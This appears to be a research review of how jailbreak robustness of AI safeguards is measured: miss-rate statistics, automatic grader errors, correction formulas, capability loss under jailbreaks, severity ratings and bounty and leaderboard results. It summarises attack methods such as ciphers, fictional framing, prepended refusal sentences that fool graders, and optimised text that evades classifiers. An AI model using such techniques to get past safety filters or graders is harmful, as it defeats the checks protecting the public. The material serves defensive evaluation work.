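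Testers can save money by stopping early when a classifier clearly fails against a strategy. If no misses are allowed, a classifier that misses 10% of a strategy's prompts will fail after ten prompts on average. Testers who stop because the results look good can't rely on ordinary confidence intervals, which assume a sample size fixed in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses Bayesian methods to decide when a test can end, and compares the shortened tests with full runs of 2,000 trials.

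### Whether the figures are too noisy to publish

A rate from only 20 prompts is worth publishing if the developer includes the count and the interval. A developer could reasonably object that "75%" alone is too unreliable to publish and that readers will treat it as a fact. But from "15 misses in 20, 95% interval 53% to 89%", readers can see both how uncertain the rate is and that the classifier has a serious weakness, neither of which they can see from the 3.0% average.

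The objection is stronger for small differences. Beyer and colleagues re-examined published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which seemed to show that o1 was better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They estimated from a chart that o1 answered 232 of 250 harmless prompts and Claude 222, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). They still accept the original conclusion because OpenAI also had larger internal tests. Their calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models received the same prompts. Miller recommends comparing such results prompt by prompt, which usually gives a more precise estimate.

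Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small tests, which are cheaper and faster and can demonstrate a large effect with 50 prompts. They cite research showing that 100 well-chosen questions can predict a model's score on a benchmark of more than 15,000. But a subset chosen to predict the average score could easily leave out a rare strategy with a high miss rate.

Some researchers set a minimum sample size. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), gives a 95% interval for every miss rate and omits only its separate severity figures when there are fewer than ten misses. But its intervals come from resampling the observed results, so a group with no misses would get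 an interval of zero width.

Requiring a minimum number of prompts before reporting a rate can prevent readers from overinterpreting a percentage based on five prompts. But it also lets a developer keep a bad result out of a report by testing a dangerous-looking strategy with fewer prompts than the minimum. Publishing the count instead, such as "3 misses in 5", avoids this. Readers can see how small the sample is, and outside testers can see which strategy to try next.

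## Deciding whether an answer counts as a miss

A count such as "3 misses in 5" is accurate only if the tester has judged all five results correctly. This is fairly easy for a filter that reads only the prompt, because the tester knows which harmful request went into each prompt and can count every prompt the filter passes as a miss. A filter that reads answers is harder to score, because it makes no mistake when it lets a refusal through. The tester must first decide whether the answer gave harmful help, and every attack success rate depends on the same decision.

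Testers with thousands of answers usually leave this decision to an automatic grader. The safeguards look worse than they are when the grader counts a harmless answer as harmful help (a false positive), and better when it overlooks harmful help (a false negative). The rates of these errors can vary by strategy, because many strategies change the form of the answer as well as the prompt. The answer may be written as a story, in code or after a disclaimer, and these forms can cause errors in a grader as easily as in a filter. Such variation can change the ranking of strategies, whereas a grader that made each error equally often on every strategy would distort all the rates but usually leave the ranking intact.

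### Graders with different definitions of harm

Graders sometimes disagree because they define harm differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested language models by attacking them. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grader.

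Wan and colleagues then ran eight graders from those papers on the same 1,040 answers, which two older Llama models had given under one attack. One of the researchers also labelled the answers by hand, and judged 4.2% of Llama 2's and 5.0% of Llama 3's to be harmful. The graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed that 918 of the answers were not harmful and that 10 were. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had labelled harmful. Graders can therefore agree on most answers overall but disagree about most of the harmful ones.

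Two of the graders ranked the models in opposite orders. The classifier published with HarmBench gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier failed to flag many of Llama 3's answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. Comparing two attack strategies instead of two models could produce a reversed ranking in the same way.

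The success rate also depends on the threshold. One grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether its answer could cause harm, two questions that graders tend to mix. In their own labels, an answer about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps, even if the steps would not work, while fake news also had to be believable enough to do damage. Only one person labelled the answers, and another might have chosen different criteria. For weapons, counting unworkable steps as harmful seems sensible, because few testers can check whether a set of instructions would work.

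### Answers in a misleading form

Graders also make plain mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. One was the HarmBench classifier, trained for this task. The other three were small general language models given a short instruction to judge whether the answer complied with the harmful request. The table below converts Gao's results into error rates and adds the success rate each grader would have produced.

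| Grader | Harmful answers overlooked | Harmless answers counted as harmful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 1% | 3% |

Gao next took the harmful answers that each grader had identified correctly and added harmless text around them without changing their wording. The additions included a polite introduction, an educational or fictional frame, and an opening sentence of refusal. At least one of them reversed the verdict for 57% of Phi-3.5-mini's answers, 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's and all of Qwen2.5-3B's. The refusal sentence alone reversed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the reversed verdicts and, after settling five disagreements, found that all 80 answers were still harmful. In two of the five disagreements,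 the refusal sentence had also misled one of the people.

The HarmBench classifier was much harder to mislead. The same additions reversed 3.4% of its verdicts, and a search for the most effective addition reversed 1 of 15, or 6.7%. But an attack that used the classifier's public weights to optimise a short added text reversed 21 of 30, or 70%. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to fool the tester's grader, so this weakness matters more when researchers use a grader's scores to develop an attack. The attack may then raise the scores by misleading the grader instead of by extracting harmful help.

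Gao's percentages probably don't apply to the graders that frontier developers use. The three language models have only three to seven billion parameters, Gao did not tune their instructions, and two of them had identified just 16 and 47 harmful answers to begin with. The effect is still plausible for larger graders. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also attribute many grading errors to irrelevant material that an attack brings into the answer. Their grader removes this material before judging the answer.

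A grader's error rates on one set of answers also don't reliably predict its error rates on another. The HarmBench classifier failed to flag 3% of the harmful answers in Gao's collection, which the classifier's developers had assembled to validate it. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, it failed to flag 21 of 48 harmful answers, or 44%. The two teams used different labellers and definitions, so not all of the gap is due to grader error, but a tester who assumed the 3% rate would hold on a new test could be badly wrong.

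These errors can hide the strategy that a filter handles worst. Suppose two strategies both truly succeed 40% of the time, one producing plain answers and the other producing fiction. A grader that overlooks 10% of the harmful plain answers and 60% of the harmful fictional ones would report 36% for the first strategy and 16% for the second. The developer would then work on the first and neglect the second, which is just as dangerous. The problem is worse if the filter and the grader are similar models, because the same fictional frame may cause errors in both. The grader would then overlook the largest share of harmful answers on the strategy that the filter handles worst.

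Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that using the same grader throughout a test isn't enough to make the results comparable, because its error rates also have to be similar for each strategy and each model. They mention research in which success rates fell as models wrote longer answers, and suggest that the grader may simply have made different errors on long answers than on short ones.

### False positives over many attempts

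When an attacker repeats a request, the grader has more chances to mark a harmless answer as harmful. If its false positive rate is 2% and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of wrongly marking at least one of ten harmless answers, and an 87% chance with 100. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would slow the increase. Still, the measured rate of success within many tries can be high even if the model never gives harmful help.

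Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, looked for this effect in five common attacks, including plain repeated requests, on four open models. They had people label 6,642 answers that one automatic grader had scored as harmful, and the people judged 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 answers per request and counts as successful if the grader flags any of them. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers allowed for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

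They adjusted each success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This can lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged answers. If each flagged answer independently has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five is. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

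The title refers to a further test, in which four other graders judged a balanced selection of 2,746 of these answers and were right only slightly more than half of the time. The selection was unusually hard, because a first grader had already flagged every answer in it and it contained few of the clear refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The result is therefore better evidence that a second automatic grader is a poor check on the first than that graders do this badly on an ordinary test. Agreement among the four graders did not guarantee a correct judgment either, since on several requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

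Union coverage, which counts a request as broken if any variant of it succeeds, has the same problem as repeated attempts. A tester who runs 1,500 variants of each request gives the grader 1,500 chances per request to make a false positive. For such measures, people should check at least one apparent success per request. Human checks of flagged answers remove false positives but don't find harmful answers that the grader marked as harmless.

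### How published graders compare

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published graders on two collections of human-labelled answers. The first contains 400 answers, including refusals. The second, from the team that developed JailMeter, contains 330 harder cases, none of them explicit refusals. Five of the graders are procedures that a general language model carries out, and Mu used the same model for all five. The sixth is the HarmBench classifier.

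JADES was the most accurate. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first collection and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongReject checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. It came second, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement, and the HarmBench classifier came third.

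JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse. It judged 85.5% of the answers in the second collection correctly, but a grader that rejected every answer would have been right about 78% of the time, because only 73 of the 330 answers were successes. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's grader counted 85 answers as successes and was wrong about 30 of them.

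The grader from *JailbreakRadar* was also among the weaker ones. Under its lenient criteria, an on-topic answer can pass by giving any of the requested information or even by expressing willingness to give it. The success rates that Chu and colleagues reported for their 17 attacks may therefore be too high, although they ran the grader on a different language model.

Results from a grader's own developers deserve some caution. Huang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 97.3% for JailMeter on the 330 answers they had labelled. On the same answers, Mu ranked JailMeter below JADES, StrongReject and the HarmBench classifier. The underlying language model was different, so both results may be correct, as a published accuracy applies only to one combination of procedure, model and answers. JADES's lead is more convincing because it also came first on a rival team's collection.

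### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

Timm and colleagues validated FAR.AI's grader on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, which none of the earlier comparisons concentrates on. The grader uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to give three scores: how far the answer complies, how relevant it is to the original request, and how much harmful content from a checklist it contains. An answer counts as a success only if all three scores reach their thresholds, which tends to make false positives rare and false negatives common.

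Members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand. A second person labelled a fifth of them again, and the two sets of labels agreed well. The grader's verdict differed from the first label on 84 answers. Reviewers labelled those again without seeing the first label or the grader's verdict, and changed 18 labels to match the grader. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, this step could raise the grader's measured accuracy but not lower it. Measured against the final labels, the grader flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers (a false positive rate of 2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 harmful ones (a false negative rate of 23.6%).

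A tester who knows both rates can correct an observed success rate. The observed rate consists of the harmful answers that the grader catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − FN) + (1 − true rate) × FP

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With FAR.AI's rates, an observed 50% becomes (0.50 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 64%. An observed 10% becomes about 10.4%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel at that level. An observed 1% becomes negative, so false positives alone could explain it. The correction is therefore of little use for a strong safeguard, and someone has to read the flagged answers.

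The correction also makes every confidence interval about 1.35 times as wide, because it divides by 0.741. Allowing for uncertainty in the two error rates widens the intervals further.

FAR.AI's error rates differ considerably between domains. The last two columns apply the correction to the same observed rates in each.

| Domain | False positives | False negatives | Observed 10% becomes | Observed 50% becomes |
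|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 15% | 75% |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19%) | 3% | 58% |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 (0%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 11% | 56% |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (27%) | 12% | 68% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 10% | 64% |

An observed 10% could therefore mean a true rate of 3% for chemical requests and 15% for biological ones. The samples are small, and with only 20 harmless biological answers, the actual false positive rate for biology could be as high as 16%. But the false negatives alone could change whether a jailbreak counts as universal. If the grader overlooks a third of harmful biological answers, a jailbreak that works on every biological request will appear to work on about 67% of them, which is below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. If the grader's errors were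 independent, such a jailbreak would reach the threshold on the 72 requests in the final stage less than one time in ten. But a jailbreak that works this well may produce clearer answers than average, which the grader would overlook less often.

The 23.6% may also be too low. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that often gave harmful help, Timm and colleagues sampled roughly equal numbers of answers that the grader had flagged and not flagged. Of the 206 unflagged answers in that part of the sample, 58 (28%) were harmful. If the grader had flagged only 10% of all the answers from which the sample came, and 28% of the rest were harmful, it would have missed about 72% of all harmful answers, not 24%. A tester can avoid this distortion by labelling a random sample, or by weighting flagged and unflagged answers by how common each was in the full test.

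Comparing strategies requires the grader's error rate for each one, and 600 labels are too few to provide that. The researchers chose answers to label without regard to strategy, so each of the 23 core strategies would have had about 11 harmful answers on average. Applying a pooled correction to every strategy doesn't help. In the earlier example, the grader overlooked 10% of harmful answers for one strategy and 60% for the other. Correcting each strategy with its own rate recovers the true 40% for both, but correcting both with the average of 35% turns the observed 36% and 16% into 55% and 25%.

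Estimating a separate rate for each strategy takes a lot of labelling. To estimate a false negative rate of 24% to within ten percentage points, a tester needs about 70 harmful answers from one strategy. Strategies that rarely succeed may not produce that many, so it is probably more useful to have people read a random sample of their unflagged answers to see whether the grader misses any harmful ones.

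### How much capability survives an attack

An answer correctly judged to comply with a harmful request may still be wrong or useless. Timm and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the answers they counted. A strategy that gets through but makes the model much less capable is less dangerous than its success rate suggests.

The two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. These scores understate the damage, because each question has four possible answers and guessing alone would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half. Cunningham and colleagues weren't reassured by the damage, because such a large difference between two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that do less.

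Later work at Anthropic, partly by the same researchers, supports that concern. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the text with a cipher. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Stronger models lost less partly because they could decode ciphers that defeated weaker ones.

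The loss was larger on questions that required reasoning. Averaged over all models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a test mainly of biology knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on a multi-step agentic task. The main results all come from multiple-choice questions, but someone building a weapon would need long, open-ended help, and the loss for that kind of work could well be higher than 7.7%.

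The 7.7% is also an average over jailbreaks, and attackers can choose the one that reduces the model's accuracy least. Zhu and colleagues ran each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology prompts and counted how many of the exchanges Anthropic's current classifier blocked. It blocked nearly all of them for most jailbreaks. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the exchanges past it but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack, which searches for text that the classifier fails to flag, got 92% to 100% past it on three models and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. With only 25 prompts, the 92% has a 95% interval of 75% to 98%, but the attack clearly succeeded often. The researchers conclude that developers should not count on a loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe.

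The loss of accuracy still matters when comparing strategies. Suppose one strategy succeeds 80% of the time but leaves the model with 10% of its usual accuracy, while another succeeds 30% of the time and leaves it with 95%. Multiplying success rate by remaining accuracy gives 8% for the first and 28.5% for the second. This product is crude, since one wrong answer may ruin a process with many steps, and a novice can't tell which answer is wrong. Reporting both the success rate and the remaining accuracy for each strategy lets readers decide how to weigh them.

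### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Severity also depends on what the model can do and how easily other people can use the attack. Anthropic published a severity scale for jailbreaks in July 2026, partly so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft common standard for its members and others that is open for comments until 21 December 2026. Business Standard reports that the framework ranks only jailbreaks related to cyberattacks.

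The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the last two likelihood. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
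| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools therefore can't earn a high rating just by being easy to find and use. Without this rule, adding the scores could give a harmless but popular jailbreak the same rating as a dangerous one that few people could find.

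A strategy that badly degrades the model's answers would presumably get a low score for capability gain, so the framework accounts for the loss that Zhu and colleagues measured. But none of the four scores is a success rate, so a jailbreak that works on 30% of requests could receive the same rating as one that works on 90% if they were otherwise equal. The rating is therefore more useful when reported alongside a strategy's miss rate than instead of it.

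The baseline for capability gain moves as other tools and models improve. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic. It may score 0 because criminals can already buy that service or get the same help from a model with fewer safeguards. This scoring makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing that one would prevent little harm. But it makes the ratings unsuitable for tracking a filter over time, because an unchanged filter could receive milder ratings each year as competitors release capable models with weak safeguards.

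## How the worst case depends on the effort spent looking for it

A tester can only measure an attack that someone has found. The highest success rate in a test is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case, apart from the errors of luck and grading already described. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible variants is a universal jailbreak. A tester who tries 100 variants at random has about a 10% chance of finding one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 variants and 95% with 3,000. A tester who tried 100 variants would probably report no universal jailbreak, while one who tried 3,000 on the same filter would almost certainly report one.

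### Queries, hours and money

Testers mainly report search effort as discoveries per thousand queries, hours until the first discovery, or the cost of finding one working attack.

Queries are easy to count from logs, but the effort behind each one varies. If one tester finds an attack with 100 handwritten prompts and another finds the same attack with a script that sends 10,000, their discovery rates are 10 and 0.1 per thousand queries. The rate also depends on whether ten nearly identical attacks are counted as ten discoveries or one.

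Hours are a closer measure of the effort an attacker needs, but they depend on skill and tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute used an algorithm to send an unnamed system thousands of prompts until it explained how to make a lethal mixture. A count of staff hours would leave out most of that work.

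Discovery times also leave out the hours spent by testers who found nothing. Suppose ten testers plan to spend 40 hours each. One succeeds after 20 hours and stops, while the other nine use all their time and find nothing. The discovery time is 20 hours, but the group spent 380 hours in total.

A cost in dollars can combine labour and computing, but a published figure may cover only the fees for using the model. Salaries and the years a team spent building its tools are harder to price.

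### Anthropic's bounty results

Cunningham and colleagues used high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries as their main measure, because the four systems in their bounty programme received very different amounts of testing. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight questions. They counted only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to exclude people who were using their access for something other than testing.

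If discoveries happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a fixed search follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly x discoveries is

e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

The lower end of the 95% interval is the λ at which x or more discoveries would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the λ at which x or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For 13 discoveries, the interval runs from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing by 695,000 queries gives 10 to 32 discoveries per million.

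| System | Discoveries | Queries | Discoveries per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The estimated rate for the old filters, 18.7, lies inside the intervals of all three newer systems. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. Participants made 14 discoveries in total against the old filters and the final system, which received 22% of the queries sent to the two. If both were equally weak, one or none of the 14 discoveries would be against the final system about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the two-stage version.

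Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, and a result at least this favourable would occur about 4.5% of the time if the new designs were no better than the old one. This suggests that judging answers in context helped, but it doesn't show which of the three systems is best. At the two-stage version's rate, a search of 198,000 queries would produce at most one discovery 48% of the time. If participants had needed 560,000 queries for their one discovery against the final system, the final system's interval would have ended where the old filters' interval begins.

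The evidence for the paper's main claim, that nobody found an attack that got all eight questions answered on the final system, is also weaker than it seems. Participants found four such attacks on the old filters, or 5.8 per million queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty. One participant who finds a good method may submit several attacks based on it, so discoveries aren't independent. Anthropic also changed the programme before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The samples should have made discoveries easier, while the lower payments for partial attacks may have discouraged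 people from submitting them. Participants also no longer used up credits with each query. If they sent more queries, the discovery rate would fall even if the filter were equally weak.

The reported hours are also hard to compare. The four attacks that got every question answered under the old filters took an average of 27 hours each, according to the participants, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. On the final system, the single high-risk discovery took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the minimum of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time, even if every attack is equally hard to find. The researchers warn that measures other than the discovery rate depend heavily on the amount of testing.

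From the logs, they estimate that participants spent a total of 1,736 hours on the final system. That is one discovery per 1,736 hours, with a 95% interval from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. The 30-hour figure covers only the participant who succeeded.

All these rates apply only to the people who took part and the methods they used. Nobody in the bounty programme got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. On its own, that result would put the discovery rate for such attacks below 5.3 per million queries with 95% confidence. But the experts mentioned earlier, who worked outside the programme, found universal jailbreaks for that version. The bound holds for bounty participants but is weak evidence about more capable attackers.

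### FAR.AI's standardised search

Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,000 random and 500 expert variants on every model instead of paying people to search freely. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly.

Running every variant on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so they selected variants in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They ran each variant on eight requests per domain and kept it if it succeeded on at least four.
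2. They ran the remaining variants on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%.

Testing on new requests in the second stage removes variants that passed the first by luck. Suppose all 1,500 variants truly succeeded 20% of the time in each of the five domains. About 420 of the 7,500 combinations of variant and domain would pass the first stage by chance, but on average fewer than one would also pass the second. The third stage reuses the 32 earlier requests and adds 40 new ones. The reuse probably matters little, because variants needed only a 50% success rate to reach the third stage.

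The table shows how many variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain in July 2026.

| Model | Random variants (of 1,000) | Expert variants (of 500) | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

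The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be luck, and the test settings probably don't explain it either. Timm and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning in the first stage and the other two at high, and they say more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

They also sent every request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 more technical requests, so some of its weaknesses took almost no effort to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave harmful answers to one of these requests, and Claude Fable 5 gave none.

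The results are for whole systems. Anthropic blocked every one of these plain requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. OpenAI blocked most of the biology and cyberattack requests to GPT-5.6 Sol at the same stage, but few in the other three domains, where the model's own refusals or later filters must have stopped the rest. Finding no universal jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that the first filter is strong in every domain.

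The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both sets revealed the same weak domains. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the rank correlation between random and expert success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A low-effort random search can therefore show where a system is weak, but badly underestimate how often a skilled attacker would succeed there.

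One person wrote the expert set, so nobody knows how much the result depends on that person. The 95% interval for Grok 4.5's 77% runs from 73% to 81%, but it accounts only for chance variation in which variants the expert wrote. A second expert might have had half as many successes, or found a universal jailbreak on a model where the first found none. The expert also wrote one set for all models, and Timm and colleagues suggest that variants tuned to a particular model or domain could have revealed even more jailbreaks.

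### What the dollar figures mean

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost in the table is the total spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Grok's 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of about $3,700. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found one for Grok 4.5 that is universal in biology. The full results therefore don't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested.

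A simple average makes a model look cheap to break if many of the jailbreaks are minor variations on one idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate what an attacker would pay to find and confirm a first universal jailbreak:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × (V / Σw) × R

V is the number of variants in the pool, and w is a variant's chance of passing both a short screening test and a longer confirmation test. Σw is therefore the expected number that pass, and V / Σw is the average number an attacker tries before one passes. R is 1 if the successful variants have nothing in common and rises as they become more alike.

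Confirming that a jailbreak works accounts for much of the cost. An attacker who wants to be 95% sure of rejecting a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75%, and 80% sure of accepting one with a rate of 85%, needs 103 attempts. Screening each variant on eight requests first avoids most of this expense. In the four domains where Grok 4.5 had universal jailbreaks, screening lowers the estimates from between $719 and $954 to between $102 and $206. In the cyber domain, Grok's simple average was $24, compared with $206 from the formula with screening. All these dollar figures come from the same test of the same model, so a cost is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's procedure.

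When a search finds nothing, Σw is close to zero and the estimated cost grows without limit. Timm and colleagues then replace Σw with 3.0, because a search that should produce 3.0 successes on average would produce none only 5% of the time. If 1,000 random variants all fail, the share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that works. In the simplest case, the lower bound on cost is about a third of the cost of running the whole pool.

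Such a bound depends on the tester's budget. A tester who ran three times as many variants without success could claim a bound three times as high for the same model. If one model would withstand a $20,000 search and another a $20 million search, this test would give both the same figure. Timm and colleagues report $14,200 for every domain without a discovery, with or without screening. Because their formula depends on each model's prices and the number of attempts, this figure looks more like a common ceiling than a separate estimate for each model.

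FAR.AI's announcement describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares Grok 4.5's simple average of $58 with a bound from the other method. When the other method is used throughout, Grok's median across the five domains is $164 and the gap is about 87-fold. That is still very large, and the ranking of the models doesn't change.

The bound also applies only to someone who searches this pool at random, and it limits only the average cost. A random search has about a 39% chance of succeeding by the time it has cost half the average. The pool represents more than 10^8 valid variants, so a working share just below 0.3% would still leave about 300,000 universal jailbreaks that an attacker with better judgement could look for. The formula leaves out the cost of building the tools, which would raise the price for a newcomer, and the cost of replacing closed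 accounts.

### Hours of expert work at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures safeguards by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compares the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. For the second, they needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

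The roughly 40-fold increase comes from one search of each system. If an expert had a constant chance of success per minute, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1-fold to about 1,600-fold. The two searches are therefore evidence that the second system was harder to break, but they provide little information about how much harder. The institute's testers also gain experience and build better tools over time, so the same team might have needed more than seven hours if it had tested the second system first.

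In a talk (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*), Davies, who leads this red team, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and gives further examples. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A single figure for "the model" would hide both differences. The UK AI Security Institute attributes them mainly to how much developers invest in safeguards and where they apply them. It also expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

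More recent systems have not clearly taken longer to jailbreak. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. This time isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven hours, because that test concerned biology.

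### Static and adaptive tests

Timm and colleagues ran a static test, in which they fixed every attack in advance, including any follow-up messages. The institute's testers and Anthropic's bounty participants could see what failed and try something else, so their tests were adaptive.

The two kinds of test gave different results for GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 variants on it in five domains, including cyberattacks, and found no universal jailbreak, while the institute's experts had found one in six hours. The two groups may have tested different versions, because OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's discovery. The institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so it's unclear whether the update explains the difference.

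Three sets of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol gave different results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model itself refused 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations. FAR.AI's static test of the whole system found no universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card states that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced those attacks and took measures against them before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

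These results are consistent. A model can fail on many jailbreak prompts while the filters around it stop them, and the whole system can withstand a fixed list of attacks but remain weak against an attacker who adapts. Someone who saw only FAR.AI's zero would think the system much safer than someone who saw only the institute's result would.

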